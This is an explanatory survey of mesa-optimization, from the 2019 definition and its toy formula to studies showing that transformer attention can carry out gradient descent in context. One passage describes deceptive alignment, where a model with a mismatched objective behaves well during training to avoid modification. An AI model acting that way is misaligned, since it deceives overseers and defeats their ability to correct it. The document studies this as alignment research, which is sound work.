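# Mesa-optimization as a research concept: what studies of in-context learning and planning made of it

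## The 2019 definition of mesa-optimization and the predictions that came with it

Mesa-optimization occurs when a machine-learning model, itself produced by optimization, runs an optimization process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, taking "mesa" from Greek as the opposite of "meta". A mesa-optimizer sits below the training procedure, in the model it produces, whereas a meta-optimizer sits above it, for instance to tune it. They were interested in safety, because a model that optimizes must have an objective, and training does not guarantee that this objective matches what the programmers intended.

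### Training, transformers and learning from a prompt

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches the possible settings of the weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. They call the loss the base objective, or, for an agent that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), the expected reward. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network computes each output in a single run from input to output, called a forward pass.

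Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. Each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a relevance score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the first position receives the weighted sum of the values. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, eight in the original design, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. A small ordinary network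 then processes each position separately. Language models use a masked version of attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The chosen token is added to the input and the network runs again, so a language model writes one token per run, or forward pass.

Large transformers trained on text are capable of in-context learning, meaning that they get better at a task from examples in the input, with no change to their weights. If a user types a few English words with their French equivalents, then a new English word, the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) measured this effect in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one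 worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The paper describes training as an outer loop that builds up a broad set of skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop that takes place within the forward pass on a particular prompt.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) deliberately leaves open whether the inner loop, in-context learning, is learning in any strong sense. A footnote explains that its terms should cover both a model that learns a new task from scratch at run time and one that simply recognizes a pattern it saw in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists how in-context learning emerges during training and why it works at run time as matters to explore. An inner loop of task-learning inside an outer loop of gradient descent looks a good deal like mesa-optimization in a diagram, but whether it is mesa-optimization depends on what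 the inner loop computes.

Planning, a second ability that bears on the idea, means choosing an action by working out where the candidate actions lead. A chess program does this by tree search: it lists the available moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best position the opponent will allow. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, programmers wrote the tree search, and a trained network estimated which moves and positions were promising. The 2019 paper is mostly about the possibility that training produces a search procedure that nobody wrote.

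### The definition and the bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for outputs, plans, policies or strategies that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this description. An image classifier does not normally qualify, because although gradient descent optimized it to make few errors, it generally runs no search when it labels a picture.

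*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs an optimization algorithm, not a smaller agent inside the network.

The definition classifies a system by its internal structure, regardless of its results. The standard illustration is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. The example comes from Daniel Filan's 2018 post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against definitions based on effects, under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By that standard, the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan thought a second case was harder to explain away. Without his liver he would earn no money,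 and it is difficult to imagine anything his liver could do that would raise his bank balance much further, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. He concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm a system implements, ideally so that one could tell from the source code whether the system is an optimizer before running it. He did not have such a definition, and in a later review of the post he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

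On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger gave two reasons for defining an optimizer by its internals, even though behavior is much easier to observe. First, he wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training has biases, usually toward simple solutions, that act on what is inside the network, so answering the question requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Second, a model's behavior on the training data doesn't fully determine what it will do elsewhere. A model that searches for good actions and a model that has memorized many rules of thumb can give identical answers throughout training and then differ on the first unfamiliar input. In an extreme case, a lookup table that stores the right action for every situation could match a search algorithm exactly, but it would take up an enormous amount of space and run fast, whereas the search algorithm is compact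 and slow.

### Two kinds of objective

If a trained model is an optimizer, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished this from the behavioral objective, which is the goal a system appears to pursue when judged from outside. More precisely, they defined the behavioral objective as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that would explain an agent's actions. Only optimizers have mesa-objectives, but every system has a behavioral objective, though it may be uninformative. A bottle cap's is "behave exactly as this bottle cap behaves".

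In the same interview, Hubinger illustrated the gap with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Anyone watching would say that it was trying to win, which is a fair description of its behavioral objective. Hubinger said it is difficult to speculate about what exactly the internals of such systems are, but he guessed that OpenAI Five contained mostly a grab bag of heuristics that training had selected because they win games, with not much search and no coherent objective that one could point to.

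For safety, the distinction matters most when a model has a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. The 2019 paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward in those mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second would competently navigate to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues called such a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned, and they called the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective the inner alignment problem. (The outer alignment problem is the older one of choosing a base objective that captures what people want.) They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective understands that it is in training and behaves well to avoid modification.

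A mesa-objective is hard to identify even when a system's internals are visible. On AXRP, Filan described to Hubinger a hypothetical maze program in which a variable named "my_utility" is set to the length of the path and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes it by mistake, so the program finds short paths. Hubinger agreed that the program's objective is the negative of what the variable name suggests, and concluded that a tool that revealed the labels but not the implementation could badly mislead its user.

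The parts of a neural network are not labeled, so researchers commonly use two methods to study what is inside one. The first is a probe, a small model trained to read a given quantity off the network's internal activations, the numbers that flow between layers during a forward pass. For example, a researcher might train a probe on a chess network to read off which piece will move two turns from now. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The second method, activation patching, tests for use. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If copying in activations from a different position changes the move the chess network picks, those activations affect its choice. Neither method alone can show whether a network is searching, because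 that depends on how its parts work together.

### When training should produce an optimizer

Having defined the thing, Hubinger and colleagues asked under what conditions it would turn up. They offered theoretical considerations and, on purpose, no demonstrations.

The main argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" for expecting mesa-optimizers is that diverse tasks favor them. The paper hypothesizes that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. Training can do this work in advance by building well-tuned heuristics into the network, or the network can do it at run time by searching. Heuristics have to work in every situation the network might meet, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one. Tic-tac-toe does not need a mesa-optimizer, since a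 few simple rules give perfect play. Chess, shogi and Go branch so widely that the best programs of the time used hand-written search, which the paper takes as a sign that heuristics alone do not scale there.

This led to the paper's most specific guess. An ordinary deep Q-network estimates a value for each possible move and has no built-in search procedure. If one were trained to play chess well, the paper argues, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". A footnote adds the condition that computational constraints are reasonable. Strong play alone would not confirm the guess, because the guess is about what happens inside the network. A strong network found not to look ahead would count against it, though the footnote leaves some room for a network so large that it can rely on stored knowledge.

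Hubinger and colleagues turned the diversity argument into a small formula. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total budget of P bits of optimization, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend f(x) of them on producing a model that contributes x bits of its own every time it runs. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning ready-made responses, and since these have to cover all N situations, each situation gets (P − f(x))/N. The model's own search does not get divided up, because the model applies all of it to whichever situation it is facing. Training should then favor the x that maximizes

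(P − f(x))/N + x

with f(x) no larger than P.

The paper leaves the quantities abstract, so this example uses invented values, P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x. Each bit of run-time search then takes ten bits of training, so x can be at most 100. The table gives the total optimization per situation at the two extremes.

| Number of situations, N | All tuning (x = 0) | All search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
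| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

With five situations, training does better to tune responses without search, but with a hundred, search does ten times better. The switch comes at N = 10 because each bit of search uses 10 bits of the training budget. The expression equals 1000/N + x(1 − 10/N), so extra search hurts when N is below 10 and helps when N is above it. Because the expression is linear in x, no intermediate value of x beats both extremes. Doubling the budget P doubles every entry in the table, so it doesn't change where the switch comes.

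These features come from the choice of f, which the paper leaves open. If search takes 500 bits to set up before it yields anything, x reaches at most 50 and the switch moves up to N = 20. With 10,000 bits available, the same set-up requirement hardly matters and the switch falls back to about N = 10.5, so in this case longer training favors search. If instead each additional unit of search takes more bits than the last, as with f(x) = x²/10, the best x is 5N until it reaches 100, where all 1,000 bits are used up. The amount of search then increases gradually as environments become more varied, with no sudden switch.

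The formula supports a prediction about direction but not about a threshold. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls it a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions" and lists several. N is vague because environments can differ in their details while sharing broad features, which makes it unclear what counts as a separate situation. The formula treats the optimization needed to build a searcher as independent of N because search is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, an assumption the paper describes as roughly but not exactly right. And x is limited by the computation available to the network when it runs. Nobody knows how to measure f for a real network, which is perhaps the biggest obstacle to using the formula for more than illustration.

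The second pressure toward mesa-optimization is compression. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behavior. In the paper's example, a list of every turn in one long maze takes up a lot of space, whereas a general method for solving mazes is short, so a training procedure that strongly favors short descriptions might produce a solver for all mazes after seeing only one. It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. In the 2021 interview, Filan asked whether search is simple by the measures that matter for a neural network, such as the size of its weights. Hubinger said he did not know, but guessed that writing a basic search into a network's weights would not be very hard.

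Model capacity matters too. A larger and more flexible network can represent more algorithms, possibly including search. A purely tabular model, which learns the answer to each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes an opposing factor, which it calls reachability. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a search algorithm may need most of its parts in place before it improves anything, so training may never find one even when search would be the best solution. Memory makes search easier, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute. The paper's example is a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next.

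Hubinger and colleagues argued that two conditions make mesa-optimization less likely. The first is built-in search. If programmers have already given a system Monte Carlo tree search (a version of tree search that samples lines of play), the network inside it has less to gain from developing its own. The second is a penalty on run time. Search is slow, so training that rewards quick answers should favor precomputed heuristics. They also conjectured, and labeled this speculative, that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a given problem can be a mesa-optimizer. But if a mesa-optimizer appears despite a time penalty, the penalty favors one that pursues a proxy for the base objective, because the base objective itself takes longer to work out at run time.

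Some of these conditions favor mesa-optimization in a large language model and others don't. "Risks from Learned Optimization" was written mostly with reinforcement learning in mind, but text from the internet is about as diverse as training data gets, the models are very large, and nobody builds a search procedure into the network. However, a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, which limits how many steps one computation can take in sequence. A transformer also lacks the kind of recurrent memory the paper refers to, though it reads its own earlier output and so can use the text it writes as memory. Taken at face value, the 2019 conditions make search across a long written answer more likely than search within one pass.

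### What the authors did not claim

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They wrote that inducing it in a system of that time would probably require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. They added that it would be hard to tell whether the attempt had worked, because there was no general, precise definition of "optimizer" and tools for looking inside networks were weak. Critics have since disputed whether the paper's definition of mesa-optimization was the right one. Hubinger and colleagues also assumed that internal search would give rise to coherent goals, but they conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

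*Risks from Learned Optimization* did cite some systems that came close. The closest, in its view, were in two 2016 papers, *RL²* by Duan and colleagues and a similar one by Wang and colleagues. Both trained recurrent networks across many different reinforcement-learning problems, and the networks learned to adapt to a new problem with their weights frozen. This is explicit meta-learning, in which researchers train the network on the task of learning itself. It was the kind of purpose-built setup that the caveat describes, and it left open whether a network trained on an ordinary task would come to optimize without anyone intending it. Asked in 2021 how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger answered "I have no idea", and then guessed that most were not.

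### Four tests of fruitfulness

Four tests help show whether mesa-optimization is useful to researchers, as distinct from being right in every detail or widely cited.

The claims above date from 2019, so later experiments can support or contradict them. The chess guess is the easiest to check, since researchers can train such a network and examine its internals. The claim about diversity is less specific, but it does predict the direction of an effect. A result obtained for other reasons and only later described as mesa-optimization is weak evidence that the concept made successful predictions.

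The concept of mesa-optimization may have prompted experiments that would not otherwise have happened, and some were proposed in 2019. A paper's use of the word in its introduction is weak evidence of this influence, because researchers would have studied in-context learning and game-playing networks anyway. An experiment is better evidence if its design only makes sense for someone looking for an internal search or an internal objective.

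Did the concept of mesa-optimization yield usable methods or designs, such as a way to detect search in a network, a training technique that encourages or prevents it, or an architecture built around the idea?

The important distinctions in the 2019 definition are between a model that searches and one that has memorized good answers, and between the objective inside a model and the objective its behavior suggests. If researchers can apply these distinctions to trained networks, two people working separately with full access to the same weights should agree on how to classify a given network.

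## Mathematical constructions: how attention can carry out a step of gradient descent

In-context learning was an obvious place to look for mesa-optimization, because the weights stay fixed and any learning has to happen in the activations. From 2022, several research groups asked whether a transformer's arithmetic can run a learning algorithm there. Most studied linear regression, which means fitting a straight line through the origin (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) to a set of examples. The textbook methods for it are short formulas that can be compared term by term with the formula for attention.

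### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains some examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and then a query input x whose label the network has to supply. A linear model predicts w·x, and fitting it means choosing w to make the squared error on the examples small:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts from some w₀ and moves against the slope of this loss. With a learning rate η, one step gives

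w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ) xᵢ

and the prediction for the query becomes

w₁·x = w₀·x + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

The last sum has the form of attention. Each example contributes its current error, yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ, in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives matrices that make a single attention head compute this exactly. The query is the new input x, the keys are the example inputs xᵢ, the values are the errors, and the output projection matrix supplies the learning rate. The only change to standard attention is to drop the softmax, so that the raw dot products serve as the weights, which is known as linear self-attention.

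The transformer's own weights, which produce the queries, keys and values, do not change. The weight w belongs to a small model of the examples in this one prompt. The layer outputs w₁·x directly, without storing w.

In a small example, the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the starting weight is 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. At w = 0 the errors are 2 and 4, so one step of gradient descent adds 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0 to the weight, and the prediction is 1.0 × 3 = 3. The attention layer produces the same prediction without computing the weight. Its keys are 1 and 2 and its query is 3, so the dot products are 3 and 6. Its values are 2 and 4, so the output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.

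| Method | Fitted weight | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.0 | 3 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Least squares (the exact minimum) | 2 | 6 |
| Copying the label of the best-matching example | none | 4 |
| Softmax attention, with labels as values | none | about 3.9 |

The last row is ordinary attention with the same queries and keys. The softmax makes the output a weighted average of the labels, so it can never exceed 4, the largest label. Linear attention has no such limit, so it can follow the line beyond the examples.

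A second layer performs the second step. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer updates the example tokens as well as the query token, subtracting from each label the part that the new weight already predicts. After the first layer, the labels 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer repeats the arithmetic on these new labels, 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, and adds the result to the earlier prediction of 3. The error halves with every layer, so the predictions run 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on toward 6. Ordinary training would change the weight instead of the labels, but it would give the same predictions.

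The learning rate is part of the transformer's weights, so the base optimizer sets it once for all prompts. In this example, a rate of 0.2 would reach 6 in a single step. Applied to the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, the same rate gives a weight of 5.2 and a prediction of 15.6 instead of 6 for the query 3. Training across many regression problems can find the rate that works best on average, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, but a single such layer cannot adjust it to an unusual prompt.

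The construction requires each token to hold both an input and its label, but in most prompts the label comes after the input. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that an earlier attention layer can merge the two by copying the label from the next position. They also proved that a transformer's position-wise network, placed before the attention layer, can transform the inputs, and that the attention layer then takes a gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs, which allows it to fit curves.

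The one-layer case can be described more plainly as kernel smoothing. When w₀ is 0, the prediction is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), a sum of the labels in which similar examples count for more. von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer fits both this description and gradient descent, but argue that the smoothing description fails with more layers, because later layers work on labels that earlier layers have corrected. The toy calculation supports them, since its second layer needs the first layer's errors to produce 1.5. For one layer, though, the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the word "optimization".

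The mathematics also draws on work older than the 2019 paper. Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that linear self-attention is equivalent to "fast weights", Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea from the early 1990s of a network that produces its own temporary weight matrix as it runs. Von Oswald and colleagues built on that result and on research into meta-learning, and called what they found "mesa-optimization".

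### Predicting the next element of a sequence

Labeled examples are an artificial kind of input, and language models train on next-token prediction. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the construction to that case. The sequence supplies its own training set, because each element is an input and the element after it is the label. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 4, the latest element. A linear model that predicts each element from the one before it has the loss

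Lₜ(w) = ½ Σ (sₖ₊₁ − w·sₖ)²

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the elements, t is the current position and the sum covers the pairs seen so far. They call this loss the mesa-objective.

Their Proposition 1 states that one head of masked linear attention can take one gradient step on this loss. It assumes that each token contains the current element, the previous element and an initial prediction of the next one. The query is the current element. The key at each position is the element just before it, and the value is the initial model's error in predicting that position's element. For 1, 2, 4 with a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the output at the last position is 0.1 × (2×4 + 4×8) = 4. The inner weight is 1.0 again, and the right answer for a doubling sequence is 8. The layer takes such a step at every position simultaneously, each with its own loss. At the position of the 2, the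 only available pair is (1, 2), so the inner weight there is 0.2.

Because of these separate losses, stacking layers does not simply add gradient steps. A second step at the last position needs the errors that remain when the weight is 1.0. Earlier positions cannot supply those errors, because masking hides later elements from them and their own estimates of the weight are worse. Von Oswald and colleagues describe naive stacking as a biased algorithm that they expect to be slower than real repeated gradient descent.

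Proposition 2 gets around this by preparing the input so that a single gradient step is enough. In one dimension, the pairs above have inputs 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5. Dividing the query 4 by 5 gives 0.8, and one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1 then predicts (2×1 + 4×2) × 0.8 = 8, which is the least-squares answer. With vectors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix, which is called preconditioning. An attention layer cannot invert a matrix, but it can carry out one step of a standard iterative method that approximates the result. With a step size of 0.1, this method moves the query from 4 to 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2, approaching 0.8, and each step takes one linear attention layer. According to the proposition, the approximation error shrinks as layers are added, so a network with many layers can minimize the loss (strictly, a version of it with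 a penalty on large weights).

Proposition 2 needs many layers because linear attention is poor at solving least-squares problems. von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed the mesa-layer to replace it. The mesa-layer solves the penalized least-squares problem exactly in one layer by updating the inverse matrix each time a new element arrives. It needs two extra vector-matrix and two extra vector-vector multiplications per step, and their implementation cannot process the positions in parallel, which is a drawback for training. The mesa-layer came directly from the hypothesis, which counts in the concept's favor as a source of usable designs. The name is slightly odd, because programmers wrote the solver into the layer, which makes it built-in optimization in the 2019 terminology.

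The main rival account of in-context learning is the induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier similar token and copies what followed it. On the sequence 1, 2, 4 it would match the 4 to the 2, by dot product, and predict 4. One gradient step also predicts 4, so the two mechanisms agree on this prompt, but they differ on the regression prompt above (3 against 4). Both need a first layer that joins each element to its predecessor, and they differ in what follows. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the error of similarity-based copying generally grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, whereas that of well-regularized linear regression does not depend on the dimension as long as the number of examples grows in proportion to it. High-dimensional data are therefore useful for telling the mechanisms apart in trained networks.

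### Exact solutions and a choice of algorithm

Gradient descent is one of several learning algorithms that a transformer can implement. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed that a single standard layer, including the softmax and the position-wise network, can perform any one of four basic operations: copying entries from one position to another, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant. They then built learning algorithms by combining these operations.

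Their Theorem 1 shows that a transformer can take one gradient step on one example with a constant number of layers and a hidden size (the length of the vector at each position) proportional to d, the dimension of the input. Theorem 2 concerns ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λw². For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with λ = 1, the ridge solution is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, so the prediction for 3 is 5. In higher dimensions this solution requires inverting a matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse as each example is added. One update also needs only a constant number of layers, but the hidden size grows with d² because the network has to carry a d-by-d matrix. For inputs of dimension 20, that is on the order of 400 numbers per position instead of 20.

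The ridge construction computes the minimum from a formula instead of taking downhill steps, so evidence that a network fits a good line to its examples is not by itself evidence that it uses gradient descent. The construction is also far more elaborate than the one by von Oswald and colleagues, who need one linear attention layer for a single step, while Akyürek and colleagues need a chain of full layers.

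Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, constructed transformers that select among in-context algorithms depending on the prompt, and supported the constructions with experiments. In one mechanism, post-ICL validation (ICL is short for in-context learning), the transformer runs the candidate procedures and then selects among them, much as a statistician compares several fitted models on data not used to fit them. Scoring candidates and keeping the best is closer to search in the 2019 sense than taking one fixed gradient step, although the list of candidates is short.

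### From what a network can compute to what training finds

These existence proofs show that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out the algorithm, but not that a trained transformer has such weights. Akyürek and colleagues describe their results as bounds on the size sufficient to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Constructions also exist for copying and for many other procedures that no one would call learning, so a construction alone does not show which procedure training will produce.

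These existence proofs remove the objection that a forward pass might have too few layers for an optimization algorithm, by showing that a few steps of a simple one fit. They may also ease Hubinger and colleagues' worry that training might not reach such an algorithm. One layer already reduces the error and a second reduces it further, so training could arrive at the algorithm gradually. The constructions also give researchers specific matrices to look for in trained networks.

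Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, separates the question of what a network can represent from the question of which solution training selects. One way to approach the second question is to find the weights that minimize the training loss. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, did this for linear attention on random regression problems, with inputs and true weights drawn from normal distributions. They proved that a preconditioned gradient step achieves the lowest possible loss for one layer. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions and the prompt has n examples, the best step size is n/(n + d + 1), for a loss averaged over the examples.

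With two examples in one dimension, the best step size is 0.5, or 0.25 in the summed form of the toy calculation. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), it gives a weight of 2.5 and a prediction of 7.5, which is too high. It overshoots because it minimizes average error over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than typical draws. If some input directions vary more than others, the optimal layer takes smaller steps along those directions. With few examples, it also takes smaller steps overall, which has an effect similar to a regularization penalty.

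Ahn and colleagues' results for deeper networks are weaker. They analyzed networks in which most of the weights are zero in a particular pattern, and proved that every L-layer network with this pattern performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The restriction rules out other kinds of algorithm, so they were looking for the best form of gradient descent. For two layers, with a further symmetry condition, they identified a global optimum. For more layers they found critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss is not necessarily at a minimum. When they relaxed the pattern, they found a critical point that combines gradient steps with a transformation of the inputs. In the simplest case, it matches a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had proposed from experiments.

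The optimal weights matter little if training never reaches them. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues soon proved that gradient descent converges to the same optimum in the one-layer regression case. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked explicitly whether training on next-token prediction produces a mesa-optimizer, so the 2019 concept supplied their research question and not just a label. They studied one layer of masked linear attention on sequences in which each element is a fixed matrix times the previous one. The matrix is diagonal and rotates each coordinate without changing its size. Its entries change from sequence to sequence, so the network cannot memorize them.

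They proved that training converges to the solution in Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, which is one gradient step from a starting weight of zero. The proof assumes that training uses infinitesimal steps and that the weights start in a diagonal pattern close to the final one. It also restricts the distribution of the first element in each sequence. Independent coordinates that average zero, such as draws from a normal distribution, satisfy this condition.

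Training finds a poor optimizer in this setting. If the first element comes from a normal distribution, the network's predictions average one fifth of the true value, however long the context. The cause is again the fixed learning rate. With a long context, one gradient step from zero predicts the true value multiplied by the step size and by the square of the coordinate's size. The right step size is therefore one divided by that square, which differs between sequences, but the layer uses the same step size for all of them. Squared error heavily penalizes overshooting on large coordinates, so training settles on a small step, 1/(5σ²) for a normal distribution with variance σ². For coordinates of typical size σ, the predictions are then a fifth of the true value. If every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of size c, the same step size is right for all of them, and the network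 predicts correctly.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that deeper or more complex networks could overcome this weakness. They also found that the convergence result is fragile, because training does not end at plain gradient descent if every sequence starts with a vector of ones. In their simulations, it ended at something resembling preconditioned gradient descent, which they conjecture is the general pattern. These proofs cover small linear networks and simple data, so experiments are needed to find out whether larger networks behave the same way.

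### Context as an implicit weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed most of these restrictions, at a price. Their result applies to a transformer block with ordinary softmax attention and any prompt. In a block, the output of attention goes into a small network whose first operation is multiplication by a weight matrix W. Call the attention output a when the context is absent and a′ when it is present. The block with context computes W·a′. The same result follows without the context if one replaces W by W + M, where

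M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the weight change M by a gives W(a′ − a), the part of the output that is missing without the context. For example, if W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 3, the block outputs 6 with the context, and it outputs 6 without the context if W changes from 2 to 6. Dherin and colleagues proved that M is the smallest change with this effect and that it always has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. They call the update implicit because the hardware never carries it out, and the block reaches the same output through a different computation.

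The theorem's generality limits what it can show about learning. It holds for untrained networks, for prompts that contain no examples, and for recurrent networks in place of attention. The update also depends on the query, since M changes whenever a changes, whereas a gradient step on a set of examples produces the same new model for all queries.

Dherin and colleagues describe the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra. Any sequence of changes to a matrix is gradient descent on some loss, because one can choose a linear loss at each step whose gradient produces that change. In the example, moving W from 2 to 6 is a gradient step on the loss −4W with a learning rate of 1. That loss has no minimum and does not depend on whether the prediction is right. If the correct output had been 2, the context would have raised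 the error from 0 to 4, and the update would still count as a gradient step. So an implicit update need not lower any loss that measures performance on the task.

To connect the implicit updates to a real objective, Dherin and colleagues choose weights for linear attention that make the update equal to a gradient descent step on the squared error of the examples. They call this an existence proof, in agreement with von Oswald and colleagues. For softmax attention they rely on experiments with small networks trained on regression, in which the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did. That comparison is the part that bears on mesa-optimization, because every transformer block has an implicit update on almost every prompt, so having one does not show that a network learns from its examples.

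## Small transformers trained on synthetic data

Researchers trained small networks on artificial tasks with known best solutions, then compared each network with the solution to learn which algorithms training produces. Some early studies used recurrent networks, and transformers came later.

### Recurrent networks and Bayes-optimal agents

The recurrent agents in *RL²* adapted to new problems with frozen weights, which showed that they learned but not what learning procedure they used.

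Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones. Vladimir Mikulik also co-authored *Risks from Learned Optimization*, although the 2020 paper does not cite it. Earlier theoretical work had concluded that an agent that does as well as possible across a whole distribution of tasks must be Bayes-optimal. Such an agent starts with the true odds of meeting each task, revises them after every observation, and acts as well as those odds allow. For example, if the task is to predict flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the Bayes-optimal probability of another head after heads, tails, heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. An agent can calculate this by remembering only how many heads and tails it has seen.

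Mikulik and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a newly drawn task. The bandits also have an exact solution, which is to play the machine with the higher Gittins index, a score calculated from that machine's history. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and ten separate training runs per task converged on the same behavior.

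A lookup table could also match an agent's behavior, so Mikulik and colleagues compared internal states as well. They used the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science, in which one machine simulates another if a fixed translation maps every state of the second to a state of the first so that their outputs agree at every step. They trained a small network to do the translation and measured its errors in both directions. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agents less accurately, likely because the trained networks store more information than they need. A Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a recurrent network may be in two different states, and a fixed translation can map the agent's single state to only one of them.

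In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that a large random network maps each possible history to a distinct state, which preserves all the information even though the network has learned nothing. Probes can mislead in the same way. To avoid this problem, they required the outputs to match as well as the states.

The 2019 definition of mesa-optimization depends on a system's internal structure, which this test examines. But the test mostly found networks keeping track of past observations. Predicting a coin takes two tallies and a formula, with no candidates to compare. A Gittins policy does compare two scores, but the experiment did not establish that the trained networks compute such scores. Meta-training produced networks that run a learning algorithm, which is not enough to meet the definition. The method also needs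 tasks with a known exact solution, although Mikulik and colleagues note that the simulation test could be used to compare any two agents.

Bayes-optimal agents maximize only expected reward and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) altered the meta-training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. The agents' behavioral objective changed in line with the training, so the result is not an example of a misaligned mesa-optimizer. It also does not establish that the agents represent any objective internally.

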